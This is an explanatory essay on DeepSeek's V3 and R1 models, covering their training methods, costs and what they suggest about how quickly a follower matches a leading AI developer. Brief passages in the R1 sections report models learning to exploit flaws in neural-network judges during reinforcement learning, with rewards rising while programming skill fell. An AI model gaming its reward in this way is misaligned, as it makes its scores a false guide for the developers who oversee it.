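# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases as evidence on how fast a follower in AI can catch up

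## The two releases and the question they raised

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, released V3, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it had made by training V3's underlying model further to work through hard problems step by step. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading general models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and R1 about as well as o1, OpenAI's model for difficult mathematics, science and programming. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, and it developed both models while United States rules kept the best AI chips out of China.

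The episode bears on the general question of how long one developer needs to match a new level of AI capability that another has reached. The first developer to reach a level is the *leader* at that level, and one that reaches it later is a *follower*. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies sometimes hold back a finished model for months, so the *released frontier*, the best that the public can use, may be less capable than the best that exists.

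### A hedge fund's research company

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng, who studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University, co-founded the fund and leads DeepSeek. The fund was buying AI hardware well before ChatGPT. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Yu Lili's (于丽丽) interview with Liang, High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan in 2019 on a cluster of 1,100 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. In 2021 it spent a billion yuan on a second cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that the fund bought the rest mainly out of curiosity. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its language-model venture DeepSeek, with the aim of building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every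 area.

Liang said in that interview that replicating an existing model is cheap, because the papers and code are public and a few training runs are enough. Research costs more, he said, because it takes all kinds of experiments and comparisons, and so more chips and better people. If he was right, a follower can move fast and spend little by replicating, but not if it also does research.

A year later, in a July 2024 interview (translated into English by ChinaTalk in *Deepseek*), Liang estimated that China's best developers still needed about four times the computing power of the world's best to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training methods, and perhaps another factor of two to less efficient use of data. The estimate is rough, but it shows how the head of DeepSeek saw the gap five months before V3. He also said that the bans on advanced chips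 were the company's problem, and that money never had been.

V3 also had predecessors. *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model from November 2023 that had 67 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). V2 followed in May 2024 with 236 billion, and its low price started a price war among Chinese AI companies. V3 has 671 billion. Few people in the West outside the profession had noticed any of this, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That probably explains some of the shock in January.

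### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model through trillions of tokens of existing text. At each point, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The result is a *base model*. It can continue almost any text, including a proof or a program, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, and may well follow one with more questions in the same style.

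Later training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can score the answer by checking it against the known one. DeepSeek put V3 through all of these stages, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a design that saves a great deal of arithmetic by using only a small part of the network for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, about one in eighteen.

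*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. DeepSeek instead reports its chip use in *GPU hours*, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Its cluster of 2,048 chips would use about 49,000 GPU hours in a day. GPU hours don't convert to compute at a fixed rate, because a faster chip does more operations per hour and a badly organised cluster leaves its chips idle part of the time. Developers also keep improving their *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability they get from a given amount of training compute, so compute doesn't translate into capability at a fixed rate either.

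For several years the main way to improve a model was more pre-training. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI showed another way with o1, a *reasoning model* that it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before answering. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single try at each. o1's scores kept rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and as it let the model work longer on each question.

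o1 was the model to match, and OpenAI made this harder by showing users only a summary of its reasoning, which it said was partly for competitive advantage. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. R1 is arguably better evidence than V3 of how quickly a new idea spreads, because o1 was a new type of model, while V3 was a very good version of a type that several companies already knew how to make.

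Both DeepSeek models are *open-weight*, meaning that the company published the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. DeepSeek calls them "fully open-source", a slight overstatement because it published no proper account of the training text. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out this gap when V3's paper appeared (Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*). R1's terms also allow *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models and used an R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning. Distillation can be a shortcut for followers, since a rival could buy access to a leader's model and train on its outputs.

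### The popular reading of January 2025

The United States had begun its export controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the controls were meant to deny China technology for advanced weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. An official quoted there tied them to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Sullivan argued that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

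After DeepSeek released R1, its free app overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store by Monday 27 January 2025, and that day Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value, a record for a Wall Street stock, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shook American confidence in 1957. The shares soon regained most of the loss, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but the interpretation of R1 as a Sputnik moment outlasted the panic.

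*DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*, a news agency report in Prothom Alo, contains nearly all of that interpretation. According to the report, a Chinese start-up had matched its American competitors for $5.6 million, using weaker chips, and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University concluded that the controls were "ineffective" at stopping other countries from developing frontier models. The article gave the $5.6 million as the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had reported that figure for V3. It thus merged the two releases into one story, which combines three claims that need separate evidence.

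One claim about V3 is that it was cheap to train. Willison concluded from the V3 paper in December that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, "at least for the 2024 version of the frontier". In *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*, Swanson and Tobin compared DeepSeek's roughly 2,000 chips with the 16,000 or more that most top companies had used. But a cost is hard to judge without knowing what it covers and what it is being compared with. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told AFP, in a report carried by Prothom Alo, that V3's training cost was in line with the historical trend of falling costs, and that outsiders could not see what DeepSeek had spent on infrastructure and research.

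The next claim is that DeepSeek had caught up. The first evidence for this came from DeepSeek's own test results. "Caught up" could mean equal on a few mathematics and programming tests, equal across the range of things people use a model for, or equal to the best models American companies had built, released or not. Evidence that DeepSeek had caught up in the first sense doesn't establish that it had caught up in the third.

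The third claim is that the export controls did not matter. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they may have sped China up, because scarcity pushed its engineers to use chips more efficiently. If so, the controls did matter, though not in the way Washington intended. Liang's complaint about the chip bans also suggests that they had an effect. Nor does the third claim follow from the other two, because a company could train one good model cheaply and still be short of chips for experiments, for serving users, or for the next model. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen similarly saw some merit in the argument that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejected the argument that high-performance AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips.

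### Why the speed of catching up matters

Investors worried about Nvidia's sales, while people who work on AI safety cared about how much time a leading developer would have for precautions. Testing a powerful model for dangerous behaviour and fixing any problems found takes time, and sometimes the cautious choice is to wait. Unless a government or an agreement slows everyone down, the leader can delay for only about as long as its lead before rivals catch up.

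Some safety plans depend explicitly on how long the leader's advantage lasts. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies for dealing with misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) partly by the time available. There might be ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, or one to three years if the United States government secures a lead. A leading company relying only on its own lead would have two to nine months. In *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes that roadmap, the leader also pauses at a chosen point and uses its lead for safety work. A plan of this kind that works with a nine-month lead may have no chance of working if the lead is only two months.

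"Two months behind" is ambiguous, though. Suppose a company called Alder releases a model on 1 January that scores 70% on some test, and a company called Birch releases one with the same score on 1 July. The *observed lag*, the time between the leader's release of a model and the follower's release of one that matches it, is six months. But by 1 July Alder has a newer model that scores 85%, so the *score gap* between the two companies' best models is 15 points. We can't tell from the size of that gap how long Birch will take to close it.

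The *expected lag* is how much longer the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. On 1 July it can only be forecast. It might be two months if Alder's latest gain came from a trick that Birch can work out from published papers, or two years if it came from ten times as many chips as Birch can buy. If Alder also has a better model that it hasn't released, Birch is further behind than any public test can show.

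A leader in AI deciding whether to pause needs to know how long a follower can be expected to take to catch up. The DeepSeek releases show, at best, how long one follower took, and even that depends on how one measures it. R1 was released 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. That is the lag if R1 matched o1 and if the count should start at the announcement. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before then, and counting from that earlier point would make the lag longer. Counting from the release of the full model would make it shorter, because OpenAI released only an early version, o1-preview, on the day of the announcement.

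## What DeepSeek's papers say about how the models were made

Whether another company could repeat what DeepSeek did in those 130 days depends partly on the kind of work involved. A paper can explain some advances well enough for any competent team, including one at a leading company, to copy them within months. Other advances depend on long engineering experience or on a particular set of chips. DeepSeek published a lot about both models, so outsiders can tell fairly well which kind each of its techniques is.

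DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with the export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by several DeepSeek engineers, lists two differences from the H100. NVLink, the connection between the eight chips in a server, carries 400 gigabytes per second on the H800 instead of 900, and the H800 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which V3's training hardly needs. So a technique addresses a limit specific to the H800 only if it reduces or hides traffic between chips in the same server, and most of V3's techniques save other resources.

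### Fewer operations per token

V3 has 61 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes every token separately. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek split the feed-forward step into 257 small networks called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token, and a component called the router selects eight of the other 256 for each token. The experts hold about 98% of V3's 671 billion parameters, so using only nine of the 257 per token in each of these layers saves a great deal of arithmetic.

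Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that uses all its parameters for every token. This doesn't show that DeepSeek was ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic, because those companies don't publish their designs. DeepSeek's own comparison table leaves the architecture of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet blank. V3's design, which uses many small experts, goes back to a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Xiong and colleagues date to January 2024.

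If a router sends most tokens to the same few experts, the chips that hold those experts delay all the others, and the rarely used experts get little training. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that training minimises along with the prediction errors. But a large penalty makes the model worse at prediction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a simpler rule that mostly replaced the auxiliary loss in V3. The router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the token, adds that expert's bias, and selects the eight experts with the highest sums. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

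Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.80 for some token, an underloaded one scores 0.79, and only one place is left. At first the overloaded expert gets the token. After ten steps its score plus bias is 0.79 and the other's is 0.80, so the underloaded expert gets the token. The bias affects only this selection. The weight given to an expert's output still depends on its original score.

DeepSeek tested the rule against an auxiliary loss on a model with 229 billion parameters. The rule raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 40.2% to 46.3%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.3% to 67.2%. In tests on much smaller models, an auxiliary loss did as well as the rule when DeepSeek calculated it over a whole batch of texts instead of over each text. So the gain seems to come from letting a single text use the experts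 unevenly, and the biases are one convenient way to allow that.

### A smaller attention memory

A language model uses all the earlier tokens to produce the next one. For each earlier token, every attention head (one of many parallel units in the attention step) needs a *key*, which determines how relevant that token is, and a *value*, the information it contributes. The software stores these to avoid computing them again for each new token. This store fills much of a chip's memory when texts are long and there are many users.

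DeepSeek's remedy, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version. Slightly simplified, the equations are:

$$c_t = W^{D} h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{K} c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{V} c_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents token $t$ in a given layer. The matrix $W^{D}$ compresses it into $c_t$, a list of 512 numbers. The matrices $W^{K}$ and $W^{V}$ expand $c_t$ into the keys and values for all 128 heads. Training adjusts all three matrices along with the rest of the model, so the compression tends to keep the information that helps prediction.

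V3 stores only $c_t$ and 64 numbers that encode the token's position, or 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary attention with the same heads would store 128 keys and 128 values of 128 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token. Zhao and colleagues give 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, which already saves memory by letting several heads share keys and values. A text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 accepts, would therefore take about 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 in Llama.

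This mainly makes the model cheaper to run. It also helps with reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate huge numbers of long answers. DeepSeek introduced the technique with V2 in May 2024, and it is unrelated to the H800's slower NVLink.

### Predicting two tokens at once

Most language models learn by predicting the next token at each position. V3 has an extra module that predicts the token after that, so DeepSeek gets more training signal from the same text. DeepSeek credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, but changed the method so that the second prediction builds on the first.

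On a 229-billion-parameter test model, the module raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7% and had small effects on most other tests, including a slight fall on MMLU. DeepSeek removed the module before testing, so the gain came from better training of the main model. Anyone running V3 can also keep the module to speed it up, on any chip. The module predicts a second token, and the main model checks that prediction while doing its next calculation. DeepSeek found that 85% to 90% of these predictions were right, which made V3 about 1.8 times as fast.

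### Eight-bit arithmetic

At the time, developers usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers, keeping 32 bits for sensitive steps. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of V3's matrix multiplications, which make up the bulk of the work. In theory, this doubles the speed of those multiplications. It also saves memory and halves the data that chips transfer when they send tokens to their experts.

The difficulty is rounding, because 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Software normally multiplies a whole table of numbers by one scaling factor so that the largest just fits. If the largest is 1,000 and most of the others are near 0.001, the small ones become zero. DeepSeek instead gave each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results inside the network) and each 128-by-128 block of parameters its own scaling factor, so an extreme value worsens the rounding only in its own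 group or block.

Errors also build up when the chip adds the thousands of products in a matrix multiplication, because its fastest arithmetic units keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. V3's training software therefore moves the running total to more precise units after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

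Zhao and colleagues attribute the 14-bit limit to Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so American companies faced it too. DeepSeek's V3 report describes observing the limit on the H800, which could give the impression that the export rules caused it. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time. DeepSeek's contribution was to make it work for a very large model and to publish how.

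### Hiding the slow connections

The 256 selectable experts in a layer take up too much memory for one chip. DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers, so in nearly every layer each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. The network between servers carries about 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, a quarter of what the H800's reduced NVLink carries in one direction. DeepSeek calculated that its chips would need roughly as much time for communication as for computation. If the chips did one after the other, they would be idle about half the time.

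DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to fill that time. It pairs two small batches of text, one for which the chip is computing predictions and another for which it is computing how to adjust the parameters. While one batch's data is travelling, the chip works on the other batch. DeepSeek had also divided V3's layers into 16 consecutive groups on different chips, and the chips with the last layers normally sit idle until the first batch reaches them. DualPipe reduces this wait by sending batches through from both ends, which requires storing two copies of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of this idle time in a training step of 20 seconds.

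DeepSeek also reduced the traffic. V3's router can send a token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. The token's data crosses the slow network once for each server, and NVLink then distributes it to the right chips there. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to handle this communication, which left about 15 percent of them unavailable for computation.

Zhao and colleagues present these choices as adaptations to the H800, but only one of them, training without tensor parallelism, clearly is. Many developers use tensor parallelism to split each matrix multiplication across several chips. The chips then have to exchange partial results in every layer, which requires very fast connections within the server. DeepSeek avoided it because the H800's NVLink connections were too slow. It therefore had to save memory in other ways, for example by computing some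 intermediate results twice instead of storing them.

DualPipe and the four-server limit mostly deal with the network between servers, where DeepSeek used ordinary 400-gigabit equipment. An H100 cluster with the same network would have the same bottleneck. Its faster NVLink would, if anything, increase the benefit of sending data once to each server and distributing it inside. V2 had already used a similar routing limit. The H800 probably led DeepSeek's engineers to take more care over communication, but without a comparison run on H100s it is hard to say how much. Most of what they built is useful on unrestricted chips, so leaders with more and better hardware could adopt it.

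The export rules had a clearer effect on the size of the cluster. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

### Scoring answers against each other

DeepSeek trained R1 with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues had introduced it eleven months earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a small DeepSeek math model.

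In reinforcement learning, the score of an answer isn't very informative by itself. A correct answer to a question that the model always gets right teaches it nothing. Training needs to know how much better an answer is than the model's usual answer to that question, a quantity called the *advantage*. The standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets it by training a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO does without this network. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other:

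$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, each answer in proportion to its advantage.

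If three of the four answers were correct, each correct one would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes therefore count for more than common ones. If all four were correct or all four wrong, there would be no differences to learn from. A later variant called DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, leaves out such groups.

GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model. For each answer, training maximises

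$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Once a good answer has become more likely by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, raising its probability further brings no benefit. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that. DeepSeek kept both limits loose for R1. It set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and $\beta$ to 0.001, and it replaced the earlier copy with the current model every 400 steps.

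Dropping the second network saves memory and computation on any chip. DeepSeek also argues in *DeepSeek-R1* that such a network is hard to train for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer. GRPO doesn't seem to give much better results, though. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

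### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first used GRPO to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. It started with V3's base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning, so it didn't show the model examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek instructed the model only to produce a reasoning process and then an answer, each between its own markers.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct answer, which a program checked against the known answer or, for programming tasks, by running the code. The other was for using the markers properly. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit the flaws of such judges in long training runs.

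In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. The answers also became much longer. The model increasingly went back over its own work, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not asked the model to check its work, but checking leads to more correct answers and so to more reward.

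DeepSeek calls the sudden increase in "wait" an "aha moment", which is a little generous, because some of the change may simply reflect a higher limit on the length of answers. The word became common after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after which both the scores and the length of the answers jumped. The base model had also seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pre-training, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek concludes that base models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning. On this view, reinforcement learning made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, and would work much less well on a weak base model.

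R1's reinforcement learning depends on questions with answers that a program can check, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing the answers took too long, and it reported that R1 improved only modestly on V3 on those tasks.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at solving problems, but it mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of reasoning, its text was hard to read, and it did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek used four further stages to make R1.

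DeepSeek first had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on these examples to produce an intermediate model called Dev1. It then applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language, to produce Dev2.

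Next, DeepSeek had the model from this stage answer many questions, and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3's base model on the whole collection to produce Dev3. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the automatic checks with two neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these networks only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

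DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. In the table, IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions about the form of an answer. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to compare the tested model's answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
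| Dev2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Training on the small set of readable examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. Most of the later work went into recovering the lost performance, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions (71.5% compared with 75.8%).

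DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Dev3 scored slightly higher on the AIME than R1-Zero had after 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. A follower with a strong base model and a large collection of good solutions can apparently train the model to learn most of the skill by imitation. DeepSeek used the same examples to train its six smaller models.

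Work on V3 and R1 also overlapped more than their release dates suggest, because DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on the outputs of an internal R1 model. In a trial on V3's predecessor, V2.5, training on such outputs raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6% to 83.2% and roughly doubled the length of the answers. DeepSeek must therefore have had a working version of R1 before it released V3, which was 105 days after OpenAI announced o1. That version may well have been weaker than the R1 released in January.

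### What was new, and what OpenAI had kept private

V3 was largely a refinement of the design DeepSeek had already tried in V2. Its new parts, such as DualPipe and its method for keeping 8-bit training accurate, were engineering solutions. DeepSeek tested each technique on smaller models before combining them in one full-size run. A company without those earlier models could read the V3 report and still need quite a while to reproduce the result.

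R1 also built on existing work. GRPO was almost a year old, DeepSeek had already used automatic checks in V3's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had shown that long reasoning improves results. The new finding was that automatic checks and a strong base model were enough to produce such reasoning. Xiong and colleagues call R1-Zero the first attempt to improve reasoning by large-scale GRPO training alone, without worked examples or a neural network as a judge.

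OpenAI had announced o1's general approach but had not published the algorithm, the rewards or the full reasoning. According to Xiong and colleagues, researchers in this period explored training a separate model to grade every step of a solution and searching through a tree of possible next steps. DeepSeek's paper showed that a developer could reach o1's level on mathematics tests without either of these more complicated methods. It also gave the reward rules and the order of the training stages. An expanded version that DeepSeek wrote some months later adds the number of questions of each type and many of the training settings.

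None of this shows how OpenAI made o1, which may work differently. But a follower doesn't need the leader's method if a simpler one gets the same result. Competitors had learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning for reasoning was worth the expense, and R1's recipe removed much of the remaining guesswork. GRPO became a popular method for training reasoning models, partly because of R1's success, as *Reasoning Curriculum* notes. Researchers have since proposed many changes to it, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates three versions through the standard deviation in the formula above. In October 2026 GRPO was still a baseline for new methods. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, reports an average gain of 6 points over GRPO on five mathematics tests.

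## What the training cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which became the best-known number of the episode. It calculated this figure by multiplying the GPU hours used in training by $2, its assumed hourly rent for an H800. It later published the same kind of calculation for R1.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
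| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: making the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster of 2,048 chips. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took a little under two months. The assumed price of $2 per GPU hour is reasonable, although DeepSeek used its own cluster and probably didn't pay anyone that rate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), by two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development,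 uses a range of $1.50 to $3.00 for the same chip. That range would put V3's training cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

DeepSeek published R1's training cost eight months after releasing the model, in the Nature version of Guo, Yang and colleagues' paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The figure, $294,000, covers only the work DeepSeek did on top of V3's base model, but some of the press took it for the whole cost. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*, for instance, reported that "all told" the training had cost $294,000. Adding the base model's pre-training and its extension to longer texts brings R1's total to about 2.93 million GPU hours and $5.86 million. DeepSeek also first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and the table in *DeepSeek-R1* has no entry for that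 work.

The V3 paper lists 5,000 GPU hours for the model's later training, or about two and a half hours on the full cluster. This figure, too, seems incomplete, since it can hardly include the work of developing the internal R1-type model that supplied some of the training examples.

Still, R1's additional training took only about 5% as many GPU hours as V3's training. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, explained the low cost in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, before DeepSeek had published that figure. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Several companies with a strong base model could therefore make a good reasoning model for the moment. He expected this to end quickly, as companies raised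 their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

### Whether the hours are plausible

Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated how much computing V3's training took. Outsiders can partly check this, because the size of the model, the amount of training text and the reported chip hours together imply how fast each chip ran, and an H800 must be able to run that fast.

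In training, a model needs about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so its pre-training needed about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Dividing by the 2.664 million GPU hours, at 3,600 seconds each, gives the average speed of one chip:

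$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3600} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14}$$

This is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. The H800's top speed is 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and, in theory, twice that with 8-bit numbers, so V3's chips would have run at about 35% of their 16-bit peak or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Neither figure is suspicious, since Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s.

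Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, published in the weeks after the release, made the same calculation and got 23% of the 8-bit peak. Its result differs because it assumed a slower version of the H800, while the percentages that Zhao and colleagues later published fit the faster one. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and concluded that, if anything, the run was surprisingly expensive for such a model. It attributed this mainly to the traffic between chips, which it estimated could have taken longer than the actual run if DeepSeek had not reduced it and overlapped it with computation.

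Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token, more than the 222 billion from the rule of six, because the rule ignores part of the attention step. Their count gives a speed of 386 trillion operations per second, and they report measuring 385 trillion. They also measured 272.8 billion tokens per day on the cluster. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, as DeepSeek said.

These numbers all come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the account is consistent and physically possible. Amodei, who accepted the $6 million for the sake of argument, noted that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, at the same speed, the run would have cost about $11 million. For a much larger deception, DeepSeek would have had to misreport the hours as well as the token count, because even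 at the full 8-bit peak, which no real training run comes near, the chips could have done less than six times the stated work in the stated time.

Another reason for suspicion was that V3 seemed too good for so little compute. Meta had used about twice as much to train Llama 3 70B, which did considerably worse in tests. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's design improvements, most of which Llama lacked, and perhaps to better data. That seems right, given how much computation V3's mixture-of-experts design saves.

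R1's training is harder to check from outside. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training after V3 had cost about $1 million, about three and a half times the figure that DeepSeek later gave. It had guessed, from DeepSeek's earlier work, that each step of reinforcement learning used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. The real numbers were 32 and 16, so R1-Zero's training involved about 5 million answers instead of the 500 million that Epoch AI had assumed. This error was mostly cancelled out by another, because each answer cost about twenty times as much as Epoch AI thought. Some answers were probably longer than it had allowed for, and chips use much less of their capacity when they generate text than in pre-training.

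### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs "on architectures, algorithms, or data". Much of the coverage left this out. The trial runs include DeepSeek's tests of its routing rule and two-token prediction on models with 229 billion parameters. The main run apparently had no serious failures, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Any failed runs would therefore be among the earlier trials.

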